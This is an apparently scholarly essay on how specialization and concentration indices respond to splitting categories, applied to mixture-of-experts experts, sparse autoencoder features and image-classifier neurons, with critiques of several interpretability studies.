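### Relative indices move the other way

Suppose we split one category, in which the unit's share is p and the baseline share is q, into two parts. A fraction a of the unit's firings in that category goes to the first part, along with a fraction b of the baseline. The category used to contribute p ln(p/q) to the Kullback-Leibler distance. Writing out the two new terms and subtracting the old one gives an increase of

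p × [a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))]

The bracket is a Kullback-Leibler distance between how the unit and the baseline divide the category. It can't be negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for any positive x, which gives a ln(b/a) ≤ b − a and (1 − a) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ a − b. The left-hand sides sum to at most zero, and the bracket is that sum with its sign reversed. So every split raises the overall distance, unless a = b, when the distance stays the same.

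The same proof works for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, because the midpoints of the two parts add up to the old midpoint. The Krugman index can't fall either, because |p − q| for the original category is never more than the sum of the absolute differences for its two parts. Hurlbert's B', which is lower for more specialized units, can't rise.

Now suppose the four categories are equally common, and the corpus has as much French from France as from Canada. Unit A fires 60 times on the first and 10 times on the second. We split French and leave the rest alone:

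| Index | French as one category | French as two | Unit A looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levins' B | 1.92 | 2.50 | Broader |
| Exponential of entropy | 2.56 | 3.41 | Broader |
| Kullback-Leibler distance | 0.45 | 0.64 | Narrower |
| Krugman index | 0.90 | 0.95 | Narrower |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.11 | 0.14 | Narrower |
| Hurlbert's B' | 0.48 | 0.32 | Narrower |

Both groups of indices reflect real features of the data. The absolute indices register an extra category that the unit uses, and the relative indices register a preference for France that the single French category had hidden.

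Economists describe this by dividing inequality into a part between regions and a part within them. Bickenbach and Bode (2008), in *Disproportionality Measures of Concentration, Specialization, and Localization*, explain that the usual generalized entropy measures capture only the part between regions. Researchers have traditionally assumed that the part within regions is zero because they can't observe it. With finer regions, some of that unobserved inequality becomes inequality between regions, which the measures capture.

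Bickenbach and Bode also show that the weights explain why an even split does not change some indices. Earlier work commonly attributed this to the baseline. The Krugman index weights each category by its size, so splitting French into two identical halves leaves it at 0.90. An unweighted version with the same baseline compares the ratios p/q and counts every category equally. It also starts at 0.90, but the same split lowers it to 0.85 because French now counts twice.

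Ecologists have formally required resistance to splitting in indices of niche overlap, which measure how similarly two species use resources. Schatzmann, Gerrard and Barbour (1986), in *Measures of Niche Overlap, I*, propose as an axiom that merging two areas should not change the overlap if each species has the same density in both. They checked 13 published indices, and several failed, including Morisita's and Pianka's.

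Pianka's index is cosine similarity. Suppose one unit has 80% of its firings on French and 20% on code, and another has the reverse. Their cosine similarity is 0.47. If we split French into 100 equal parts, it rises to 0.94, which makes two units with opposite preferences look nearly identical.

A modified version of Horn's index passes. Colwell and Futuyma had given the same formula in 1971, and it equals 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence in base-2 logarithms. Schatzmann and colleagues note that merging two categories leaves indices of this type unchanged as long as the ratio of the two species' shares is the same in both categories. This is the a = b condition in the proof above.

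### Colwell and Futuyma's demand

Colwell and Futuyma argued that a measure of niche breadth should not depend on how many resource states the ecologist lists, and that it should account for how distinct those states are for the organism. They introduced these requirements with the example of a koala that is "really" a generalist on eucalyptus leaves.

They imagined five species of soil mite living along a slope from a dry hillside to a wet stream bank. At each of four sites, an ecologist samples ten plots. The mites are equally tolerant of moisture wherever they live, but their measured breadth varies from site to site, for three reasons:

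- **Range:** at one site the plots cover only part of the moisture gradient, so the species found there occupy more of the ten plots and look broader.
- **Spacing:** at another, the plots crowd together at certain moisture levels, and species that prefer those levels look broader.
- **Nonlinearity:** equal steps in measured moisture may not be equal steps for a mite.

All three have counterparts in a neural network. A unit that responds to every kind of legal text scores as a generalist in a corpus of ten kinds of contract, but as a specialist in a corpus of ten school subjects. If eight of ten categories are programming languages, a unit that responds to code looks broad and one that responds to poetry looks narrow. Two topics that seem far apart to a person may be close together in the model's representations.

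Colwell and Futuyma suspected that the range problem had produced a false result in another study, which found that species had narrower niches on transects with more species. A transect that covers a short stretch of the gradient tends to contain fewer species and to make each one's niche look broader, which could produce the correlation by itself. Krebs (2021) recommends sampling the full range that all the species together occupy, but no further.

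To address the other two problems, Colwell and Futuyma proposed weighting the resource states. They used the rest of the community to measure how distinct a state is, reasoning that the plants and animals living in a plot reflect everything about it that matters to a mite. A state's weight is its share of all individuals in the table, multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler distance between its mix of species and the overall mix. They rescaled the weights to sum to 1, copied each column in proportion to its weight, and applied the usual formula to the expanded table.

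In their small example, a species has 2, 5 and 1 individuals in three states with weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Expanding the row to ten columns according to these weights gives five 2s, one 5 and four 1s. Levins' B rises from 2.13 out of 3 to 7.37 out of 10. The state with most of the individuals counts for less after the expansion because it is hardly distinct from the others.

In a larger example with 12 states, two species each use eight states equally, so both have an unweighted breadth of 0.824 on a scale from 0 to 1. With weighting, the species that uses the four most distinctive states scores 0.931, and the one that avoids them scores 0.490.

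These scores match an expansion to ten columns, but Colwell and Futuyma recommend 10,000 and say that the number should be much larger than the number of states. With 10,000 columns, the same two species would score about 0.98 and 0.87. The entropy version of the index approaches 1 as the expanded table grows, for the same reason as the entropy ratio above, so a method meant to remove the effect of one arbitrary number introduces another. The version based on Levins' B levels off as the table grows.

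A second objection is that the weighted index can change when we split a single state evenly. Each half gets half the weight, as it should, but also half the individuals. In the small example, splitting the first state turns its five 2s into five 1s, and B falls from 7.37 to 5.76. Using averages in the row, while still calculating the weights from counts, avoids this because splitting a category evenly doesn't halve its average.

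The weights also depend on which other species are in the table. To avoid circularity, Colwell and Futuyma leave out the species they are scoring, so every species has its own set of weights. For a network, this would mean scoring each unit with slightly different weights, all of which would change if the researcher added or removed units. Colwell and Futuyma called the method a fine adjustment that could not rescue a poor research design, and they concluded that comparing the diets of the koala and the opossum was still impossible.

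### Where economists draw the lines

Studies of European integration disagreed about whether industries were becoming more concentrated, and Bickenbach and Bode attributed this partly to differences in how finely the studies divided regions and industries. The number of categories also affects the range of possible scores. Aiginger and Davies reported a figure of 58.6 equal-sized industries for the typical country, which would be impossible in Palan's data because it had only 51 industries.

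Geographers call this general difficulty the *modifiable areal unit problem*. Results can change with the size of the regions, because larger regions average away more of the variation inside them. They can also change with where the boundaries are drawn, even when the number of regions stays the same.

Suppose a unit fires 50 times on French legal texts, 50 times on French recipes and never on English texts of either kind. If the categories are French and English, its Levins' B is 1, which makes it a perfect specialist. If they are law and recipes, its B is 2, which makes it a complete generalist. Both groupings have two categories, so no correction for the number of categories, k, could remove the difference.

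Bickenbach and Bode also describe a *checkerboard problem*. Most indices ignore where regions are, so they give an industry the same score whether its regions are neighbours or lie at opposite ends of the continent. Bickenbach and Bode address this by including activity in neighbouring regions when scoring each one. Topics have no locations, but some are more similar than others, and ecologists have built indices that account for similarity between categories.

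### Counting similar categories as less than two

In 1982 C. R. Rao proposed measuring diversity as the expected dissimilarity between two randomly drawn individuals. If all pairs of different species are completely dissimilar, this equals the Gini-Simpson index, which is 1 minus the HHI. Leinster and Cobbold's *Measuring diversity* gives a single formula that covers Rao's index, the Shannon entropy, Simpson's index and the number of species.

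The formula needs a similarity Z for every pair of categories, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. The first step is to add up the shares of all the categories, each multiplied by its similarity to the category in question. *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) explains this sum as the category's "ordinariness". A category is ordinary if much of the unit's response goes to it or to categories like it. The diversity of order q is then

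(Σ p × ordinariness^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

If no two categories are at all similar, each category's ordinariness is its own share and the formula gives the Hill number. At order 2, whatever the similarities Zᵢⱼ, the formula gives 1/(Σᵢ Σⱼ Zᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ), which equals 1/(1 − Rao's index).

Take unit A with French split evenly, so that its shares are 0.35, 0.35, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the two kinds of French have a similarity of 0.95, each has an ordinariness of 0.35 + 0.95 × 0.35 = 0.68, while the other three categories stay at 0.1. The diversity depends on the similarity as follows:

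| Similarity between the two kinds of French | Diversity of order 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.64 |
| 0.5 | 2.52 |
| 0.95 | 1.97 |
| 1 | 1.92 |

At a similarity of 0.95, splitting French barely changes unit A's four-category score of 1.92. At a similarity of exactly 1, the split doesn't change it at all. This meets a requirement listed in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, that merging two identical species should leave the diversity the same.

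This index is also the first so far that accounts for whether a unit's concepts are related, as the definition of a polysemantic unit requires. A unit that responds equally to two concepts scores 1.05 if they are Danish and Norwegian, with a similarity of 0.9, and 2 if they are Danish and recipes, with a similarity of 0. Levins' B is 2 in both cases.

The similarities are difficult to determine. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) suggests using the proportion of evolutionary history that two species share, or their positions in a taxonomy if nothing better is available. It describes as crude the most popular indices' assumption, made by leaving similarities out, that any two different species have a similarity of 0.

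Topics have no agreed family tree. A researcher could ask people to rate how similar topics are, or could measure how close they are in the model's own representations, which is nearer to Colwell and Futuyma's idea of taking the organism's point of view. The two sets of similarities may differ. If a model represents two unrelated subjects in similar ways, a unit that responds to both will look monosemantic by the model's similarities and polysemantic by people's ratings. This difference can change the score considerably. In the table, lowering the similarity from 0.95 to 0.5 raises it from 1.97 to 2.52. With 5,000 categories, people would also have to rate about 12.5 million pairs.

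### Are experts broad or fine-grained?

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) conclude that the experts in a mixture-of-experts model are fine-grained task specialists. One expert, for example, closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Some researchers believe that experts specialize in broad domains such as biology, and others think they respond mainly to particular tokens or to syntax, but the paper concludes that both views are incomplete. Part of the paper's evidence comes from changing the number of categories.

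The categories came from the model's own output embedding matrix, which holds a list of numbers for every token the model can produce. The k-means algorithm grouped tokens with similar lists into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 clusters, and the analysis covered a million tokens. An expert's score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its distribution over clusters and the average distribution of the experts in its layer. With base-2 logarithms, the score runs from 0 to 1.

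Each expert gets a *routing specialization* score, based on the tokens the router sends to it, and a *functional specialization* score, based on the next tokens its output promotes most strongly. The table gives both scores for two experts in OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. The second expert responds to fragments of names, many of them Asian or African.

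| Clusters (k) | LaTeX expert: routing | LaTeX expert: functional | Names expert: routing | Names expert: functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.049 | 0.112 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.026 | 0.111 | 0.122 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.165 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.294 | 0.186 | 0.091 |
| 5,000 | 0.065 | 0.349 | 0.176 | 0.130 |

In the model's late layers, functional specialization was generally much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the experts are fine-grained specialists, because broad domain specialists would already have scored highly with 10 clusters.

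But the Jensen-Shannon divergence can't fall when categories are split into finer ones, whatever the expert does. The proof establishes only the direction, so the size of any rise could still be informative. We can test this with an invented expert that is broad by construction. Three-quarters of its output falls in a domain that makes up a tenth of the layer's output, and both inside and outside that domain it uses tokens in the same proportions as the layer. There are 5,000 equally common fine clusters, 500 of them in the domain, and we merge these to form the coarser groupings.

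| Clusters (k) | Broad expert, domain is one of the 10 clusters | Broad expert, fine clusters merged at random | LaTeX expert, functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

If the coarse clusters match the domain, the broad expert's score doesn't rise, as Herbst and colleagues expected. If they cut across it, its score rises even more steeply than the LaTeX expert's. The argument therefore depends on whether the 10 clusters correspond to domains, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. The only example Herbst and colleagues give at k = 10 is a cluster of word stems that includes "analys", "walked" and "argued". Their example at k = 50 is three-digit numbers, and subjects such as economics and computing appear among their examples only at k = 1,000.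 An expert in all of biology might score low with 10 clusters because none of them is about biology.

Even at a single k, the score doesn't measure how broad an expert is. A second invented expert, which puts 54.5% of its output into five of the 5,000 clusters and otherwise matches the layer, also scores 0.34. Levins' B is 878 for the broad expert and 17 for the narrow one. Reporting an absolute index at the finest level alongside the divergence would test the claim more directly.

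Scores at different values of k are harder to compare because k-means starts afresh for each k, so the clusters are not nested. When a fine cluster overlaps two coarse ones, the proof that the score cannot fall as k increases no longer applies. The names expert's routing score falls from 0.186 at 1,000 clusters to 0.176 at 5,000.

The second is a correction for sampling noise. Herbst and colleagues calculate the score of an expert that drew the same number of tokens at random from the layer's average, and subtract this from the real score. The amount subtracted grows with k. For an expert with an average share of the million tokens, it would be about 0.001 at k = 1,000 and 0.007 at k = 5,000, an increase that could explain over half of the names expert's fall. The correction guards well against the small-sample bias described in the previous section, but it doesn't address the splitting problem,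 because a random expert has no true specialization at any k and so can't show how a broad specialist's score would grow.

Comparing the two kinds of score at the same k avoids the splitting problem. With 5,000 clusters, the LaTeX expert scores 0.065 for the tokens it receives and 0.349 for the tokens it promotes. This gap fits the description of an expert that takes in varied text and does one narrow thing with it. Part of the gap may arise, however, because the functional score uses only the most strongly promoted tokens.

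Herbst and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on clusters. They gave a language model 20 text sequences on which an expert was highly active and asked it to describe the expert's role. A second model used the description to distinguish sequences that activated the expert from sequences that activated other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy. The researchers also wrote new sentences to trigger 30 of the experts, and in most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word.

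This is better evidence that experts have describable roles than that those roles are narrow. Both the descriptions and the positive test examples came from each expert's 40 most active sequences, so neither covers weaker activity. Some of the failed descriptions were too narrow. One expert's label mentioned verbs of achievement and overcoming, but the expert also responded in contexts that called for ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", and the second model recognized only a tenth of the expert's examples.

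### When the categories split by themselves

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to get categories from the model. Instead of choosing topics, a researcher could use the autoencoder's features as columns and count how many of them a neuron or an expert responds to. But the researcher still chooses the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, and a larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. For example, a feature for French might become separate features for French law, French recipes and French news.

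All the results in this section apply when the columns are features. If a dictionary grows tenfold because every feature splits into ten equal parts, a neuron's Levins' B, calculated from counts, also grows tenfold, so unit A would go from 1.92 to 19.2. If the splits are uneven, relative indices rise too. Real dictionaries don't split this neatly, and as with k-means, a larger one may not refine a smaller one, so even the direction of the change is uncertain.

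If features are the rows, splitting a feature changes the units we score. The original French feature responds equally to three topics, so its B is 3. Each of the three new features responds to one topic, so its B is 1. The response to French now comes equally from three features instead of one, so the HHI of the French column falls from 1 to 0.33. Specialization has risen and localization has fallen, although the model is the same. A study that compares autoencoders of different sizes could therefore find more specialized features in the larger ones only because their dictionaries are larger.

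An index that accounts for similarity between categories, such as Leinster and Cobbold's, could reduce the problem. Each feature has a direction in the model's activation space, and if the new features point in nearly the same direction, the index would count them as little more than one. It would not help if the features had related meanings but pointed in quite different directions.

The alternative is to define the categories independently of the autoencoder, for example with a set of labelled texts, and use the same set for every dictionary and model. The columns then stay the same while the rows change. The drawback is that the labels reflect distinctions people make, so a unit that responds to some other distinction, as the mites did to dampness, will look like a generalist.

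## Image networks: different scores for the same units

Image classifiers are convenient for comparing specialization scores. Each photo in the ImageNet dataset, for example, has one of 1,000 labels, so the categories don't overlap, and researchers can calculate several scores from the same activations. Most studies that did this appeared before 2021 and scored single neurons in networks that are now very old. Since 2025, researchers have turned to sparse-autoencoder features in newer models. They often judge a feature by how similar the images that activate it look instead of by class labels, and some have checked their scores against people's judgements.

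### Three scores in AlexNet

Several early papers reported that some hidden units detect whole objects, such as lamps, but the papers used different scores. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) calculated these scores for one set of units. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photos through AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They analysed 5,210 units from its last convolutional layer (conv5) and the two layers after it (fc6 and fc7).

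Localist selectivity is the strictest of the scores. A unit is localist if every photo from one class activates it more strongly than any photo from any other class. Precision is the share of the 60 photos activating a unit most strongly that belong to the most common class among them. In 2015, Bolei Zhou and colleagues proposed calling a unit an object detector if its precision is above 0.75. The class selectivity index compares a unit's mean activation for its top class with its mean activation for all other photos.

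No unit was localist. In fc7, only 14 units had a precision above 0.9, but 1,487, or two-thirds of those tested, had a class selectivity index above 0.9. The correlation between the two scores was 0.38. In some units they were far apart, as the table shows, with precision calculated from the 100 strongest photos:

| Unit | Class selectivity index | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| fc7.31 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
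| fc6.582 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc6.1199 (Monarch butterflies) | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7.255 (Monarch butterflies) | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| conv5.78 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| conv5.0 | 0.55 | 0.77 |

Both scores overstate how well the two Monarch units detect butterflies. Of the 60 photos that activate fc6.1199 most strongly, 59 show Monarchs, but these are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photos, and another 72 Monarch photos don't activate the unit at all. When photos are ranked by how strongly they activate fc7.255, 8% of the Monarch photos come before the first photo of anything else. This was the best result for any unit tested, but a unit would need 100% to be localist.

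Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern in two later networks, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They examined 49 units that Network Dissection, an automated method, had labelled as bus detectors because the image regions that activated them overlapped with regions labelled "bus". All 49 had a higher mean activation for buses than for other images, with class selectivity indices from 0.34 to 0.82. But no unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most. In the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest overlap had no buses among its top 100 images.

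### Why the scores disagree

One reason is that most photos don't activate a typical unit. For fc6.1199, 83% of them give an activation of zero. A class mean therefore depends on how many of the class's photos activate the unit as well as how strongly they do so, whereas precision depends only on the strongest responses. Consider an invented unit, tested on 1,000 classes of 1,000 photos each:

| Class | Photos that activate the unit | Activation when active | Class mean |
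|---|---|---|---|
| Maypole | 50% | 10 | 5 |
| Orangutan | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| Each other class | 5% | 10 | 0.5 |

One unit has a class selectivity index of 0.82, with maypole as its top class. But its precision is highest for orangutan, because the 20 photos that activate it most strongly all show orangutans, while the next 80 could come from almost any class.

A real unit, fc7.0, has the same combination. Its class selectivity index is 0.813 for "maypole" and would be 0.808 for "chainsaw", but its highest precision is only 0.14, for "orangutan".

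Gale and colleagues also constructed two extreme cases. If only one photo activates a unit, the index is 1, the same as for a perfect detector. If a unit responds strongly to everything but slightly more to one class, the index can be as low as 0.06 even though the precision is 1. The second case also shows the zero-point problem, because subtracting the response common to all classes would raise the index to about 1.

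The number of classes also matters. With 1,000 classes, a class can reach an index of 0.8 with only about 1% of the summed class means, so many classes can have a high index at once. A unit that responded equally to 112 of 1,000 classes, and to nothing else, would score 0.8 for each of them, whereas with ten classes only two could share that score. Near-ties were normal in AlexNet, where the average index in fc7 was 0.848 for a unit's top class and 0.831 for its second.

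Gale and colleagues prefer measures from signal detection, which describe how well a threshold on a unit's activation separates one class from the rest. At the best threshold for fc6.1199, the share of Monarch photos above the threshold is 82 percentage points higher than the share of other photos above it. This difference, called informedness, suggests a fairly good detector, but they report that about 99% of the photos above the threshold are not Monarchs.

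Both can be true because the class list is long. Suppose 94% of the photos in one class and 12% of those in every other class exceed a threshold, which is also a difference of 82 points. With 1,000 equal classes, 99% of the photos above the threshold are false alarms, but with ten classes only 53% are. The false-alarm figure matters to someone who wants to find butterflies with this unit alone. Informedness is better for comparing units across datasets because it doesn't depend on how many other classes there are.

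### Scores from the top 100 images

In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) computed each neuron's class index from only the 100 images that activated it most. The index is (100 − M)/99, where M is the smallest number of classes that covers a chosen fraction of the neuron's activation on those images. It is 1 if all the images belong to one class and 0 if they belong to 100 different classes. In the network VGG-M, they found almost no class-selective neurons in the early layers, but more than half of the neurons in the fifth layer scored above 0.6, which means that 40 or fewer classes covered the chosen fraction.

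They set the fraction to 100%, so M is the number of classes present, or the Hill number of order 0. Suppose a neuron's top 100 images include 90 ladybugs and one image from each of ten other classes. Its index is 0.90, the same as for a neuron whose images are spread almost evenly over 11 classes. Levins' B is 1.2 for the first neuron and 11 for the second.

Neurons in early layers can be specialized even when their class selectivity is low. A first-layer neuron in VGG-M receives input from a patch of only 7 by 7 pixels, which is too small to show most objects. Rafegas and colleagues also measured colour selectivity, and by that index 40% of first-layer neurons were selective. A table with object classes as its columns would not show this kind of specialization.

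*Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also starts from the 100 images that most strongly activate each neuron, here in VGG-16, and counts how many belong to each of the 1,000 classes. It grades how "multi-faceted" a neuron is by dividing an entropy-based measure of evenness by the Gini coefficient. With only 100 images for 1,000 classes, the Gini coefficient must lie between 0.9 and 0.999, so nearly all the variation in the grade must come from the entropy. The paper finds more single-concept neurons in deeper layers, as Rafegas and colleagues did, but both results describe only the strongest responses.

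### Do people see what the scores measure?

Gale and colleagues also tested whether people could recognize what a unit responds to. They used an image generator to create 100 images that strongly activated each unit, then asked participants whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, what it was. At least 80% of participants said yes for only 4% of conv5 units and 3% of fc6 units.

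Among those units, the participants' answer matched the class with the highest selectivity index for none of the conv5 units and 19% of the fc6 units. It matched the class of the photo that activated the unit most strongly somewhat more often, for 34% of the conv5 units and 23% of the fc6 units. For one conv5 unit, participants saw dogs and the strongest photo showed a retriever, but the class with the highest index was "monitor". These percentages are rough estimates because they are based on only about 75 units, but they give little reason to use the index for labelling.

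Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected much more data with a different task. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine models. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newer models were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. In an appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues report no meaningful relation between how sparse a unit's activations were and how well participants did.

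The following year, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replacing the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each new image, their method calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating examples and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The method treats the image with the larger result as the more likely answer. A unit's *machine interpretability score* is the probability that the method assigns to the correct answer, averaged over 20 pairs of new images.

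| Comparison with human scores | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Individual units | 0.80 |
| Highest correlation possible, given noise in the human scores | 0.82 |
| Model averages | 0.98 |
| Newly tested units | 0.85 |

For the last row, they used the machine score to select the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks, then tested people on them. This is a good test because the predictions came before the human results, although selecting extreme units tends to raise a correlation. They later scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

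*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the human task. It repeated the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's ranking. These reveal little about what the unit responds to, so accuracy should have dropped to 50%, but it was 60.0% for units in ResNet-50 and 53.6% for units in ViT-B/32. Participants could apparently rule out the new image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

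Correcting for this shortcut reverses a 2023 ranking in which ResNet-50 seemed slightly more interpretable than ViT-B/32, at 83% to 80%. ResNet-50 scores 23 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 scores about 26 points above its own. The same shortcut could raise the machine score, because that score also uses similarity to the weakly activating examples.

### From class labels to image similarity

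The study that comes closest to testing a concentration index against human judgement is by Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They mainly studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between the images that activate a unit, with more weight on images that activate it strongly:

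score = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ is the unit's activation on image i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j according to a separate model called an encoder. Both sums cover all pairs of different images. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but that could not produce the scores near 1 that the paper reports for features that rarely fire.

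This score is closely related to the HHI. Suppose the similarity is 1 for two images of the same class and 0 for any other pair, and the unit fires equally strongly whenever it fires. The score is then the proportion of pairs of different firings in which both images belong to the same class, which is the HHI corrected for small samples. With graded similarities, the reciprocal of the score is Leinster and Cobbold's diversity of order 2, except that the score doesn't pair each image with itself.

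Pach and colleagues tested the score on 1,000 pairs of units. For each pair, three people saw the 16 strongest images for each unit and chose the set that looked more similar and more focused on one thing. The majority chose the unit with the higher score 79% of the time, and agreement depended on how far apart the two scores were:

| Difference in score | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 56% |
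| 0.2 to 0.3 | 71% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 94% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 100% |

The paper's main text gives 93.5% for the last row, but the trend is clear with either figure. The overall figure of 79% is probably too high for randomly chosen features, because the study deliberately included many pairs with large score differences. Scores in the study's CLIP autoencoders had a standard deviation of just under 0.2, so two random features would typically differ by about 0.2. At that difference, people agreed with the score about two-thirds of the time.

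The participants judged how similar the images looked, which is also what the score measures. Their agreement with the score shows that the encoder's similarities resemble people's, so the score can replace a person's judgment of a unit's strongest images. This agreement doesn't show that the unit's weaker activations have the same focus, or that the network uses the unit for the concept people see.

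The choice of encoder also affects the score. In the last layer of CLIP, the features of one autoencoder averaged 0.19 with the encoder DINOv2 but 0.61 with a smaller version of CLIP. CLIP's original neurons averaged 0.01 and 0.48, respectively. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, attribute such differences to how the encoders represent images. In their data, the average similarity between two images was 0.52 with CLIP and only 0.07 with DINOv3, so CLIP makes every unit look more monosemantic. Scores from different encoders are therefore not comparable, even though Pach and colleagues found that scores from both of their encoders matched people's judgments about equally often.

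Filus and Pokuciński propose a score that needs no encoder. They list the autoencoder features that each image activates, then average the overlap between lists across pairs of images that activate the unit. The correlation between this score and the similarity score ranged from 0.22 to 0.93, depending on the model and the autoencoder.

In one example, two features had similarity scores of about 0.3. The first responded to islands and musical instruments, and the second responded to a wider mixture of animals, textures, boats and food. The overlap score was 0.12 for the first and 0.05 for the second. This seems right, but Filus and Pokuciński collected no human ratings to test whether their score is generally better. The overlap also depends on the autoencoder's dictionary, so feature splitting could change it.

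An average similarity also can't distinguish two clear meanings from one vague one. Suppose half of a unit's many images show koalas and half show hockey, with a similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0 between them. The score is 0.45, the same as if every pair of images were loosely related, with a similarity of 0.45. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, treat clarity and polysemanticity as separate measures.

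### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the flawed task with two in which participants could not answer by eliminating a wrong option. Participants first saw examples of what activated an autoencoder feature. They then either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected the feature to respond or described in words what it represented. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people and tested features from six models. In the clicking task, where chance is 50, ViT-B, a conventional classifier, scored highest at 86, and DINOv2 scored lowest at 71.

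A concentration index did track these results, but Colin and colleagues computed it over the pixels of an image, not over classes. They used the Hoyer index, (√n − √B)/(√n − 1), where n is the number of pixels and B is Levins' B for the pixels' shares of a feature's response. Models with more concentrated responses scored higher on both clicking (a correlation of 0.91) and the plausibility of the descriptions (0.99). These correlations are weak evidence because the study had only six models and tested several other properties. The index also measures only concentration within an image, so a feature can score high even if it responds to many unrelated kinds of image.

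Participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score and the second-lowest score for plausible descriptions. Testing whether people can predict a feature's responses therefore gives better evidence of understanding than asking them how clear the feature seems.

None of these studies compared the HHI or Levins' B of a unit's class shares with human ratings of the same unit. Pach and colleagues planned to release data including the participants' choices and every tested unit's activations on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images. A researcher could calculate both indices from those activations and check whether they predict people's choices as well as the similarity score does.

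## Language models: concentration scores for experts, features and neurons

Text has no equivalent of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so researchers scoring units in a language model must choose their own categories, such as exam subjects, languages or the tokens in the model's vocabulary. They must also choose which part of the unit-by-category table to score. A unit's row shows how specialized it is, but several recent papers on specialization score columns or totals instead.

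### A busy expert may or may not be a specialist

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that experts specialize far less than people commonly believe. They grouped the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine domains such as mathematics and biomedicine. For each layer of a model, they calculated the average weight that the router gives each expert in each domain, measured at the last token of each question. They then averaged each expert's weights over the nine domains and calculated the Gini coefficient of those averages.

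The Gini was about 0.9 in all three models tested. The last column of the table below gives the number of equally used experts that would produce each value. If a model always used the same m of its E experts equally, its Gini would be 1 − m/E.

| Model | Experts per layer | Used per token | Gini | Equally used experts with the same Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 0.896 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 0.921 | 5.1 |
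| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.947 | 6.8 |

Qwen3 and OLMoE both concentrate their work on the equivalent of about seven experts. Qwen3's Gini is higher because it has more idle experts, and adding zeros to a list always raises the Gini. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that larger pools of experts amplify the dominance of a few, since Qwen3 has the most experts and the highest Gini.

The larger problem is that these averages measure how much routing weight each expert receives, not how that weight splits between domains. The next table shows three invented layers with eight experts each. Each cell gives an expert's share of the routing weight for law, then for medicine.

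| | Layer X | Layer Y | Layer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 35%, 35% | 35%, 35% | 70%, 0% |
| Expert 2 | 15%, 15% | 30%, 0% | 30%, 0% |
| Expert 3 | 35%, 35% | 35%, 35% | 0%, 70% |
| Expert 4 | 15%, 15% | 0%, 30% | 0%, 30% |
| Experts 5 to 8 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Gini of the averages | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Overlap of the top two experts | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every working expert in layer X divides its weight equally between the two subjects and has a Levins' B of 2, while every working expert in layer Z handles only one subject and has a B of 1. The Gini is 0.60 in both layers because experts 1 to 4 have the same average weights in all three layers. A high Gini can therefore occur whether or not the experts are specialized.

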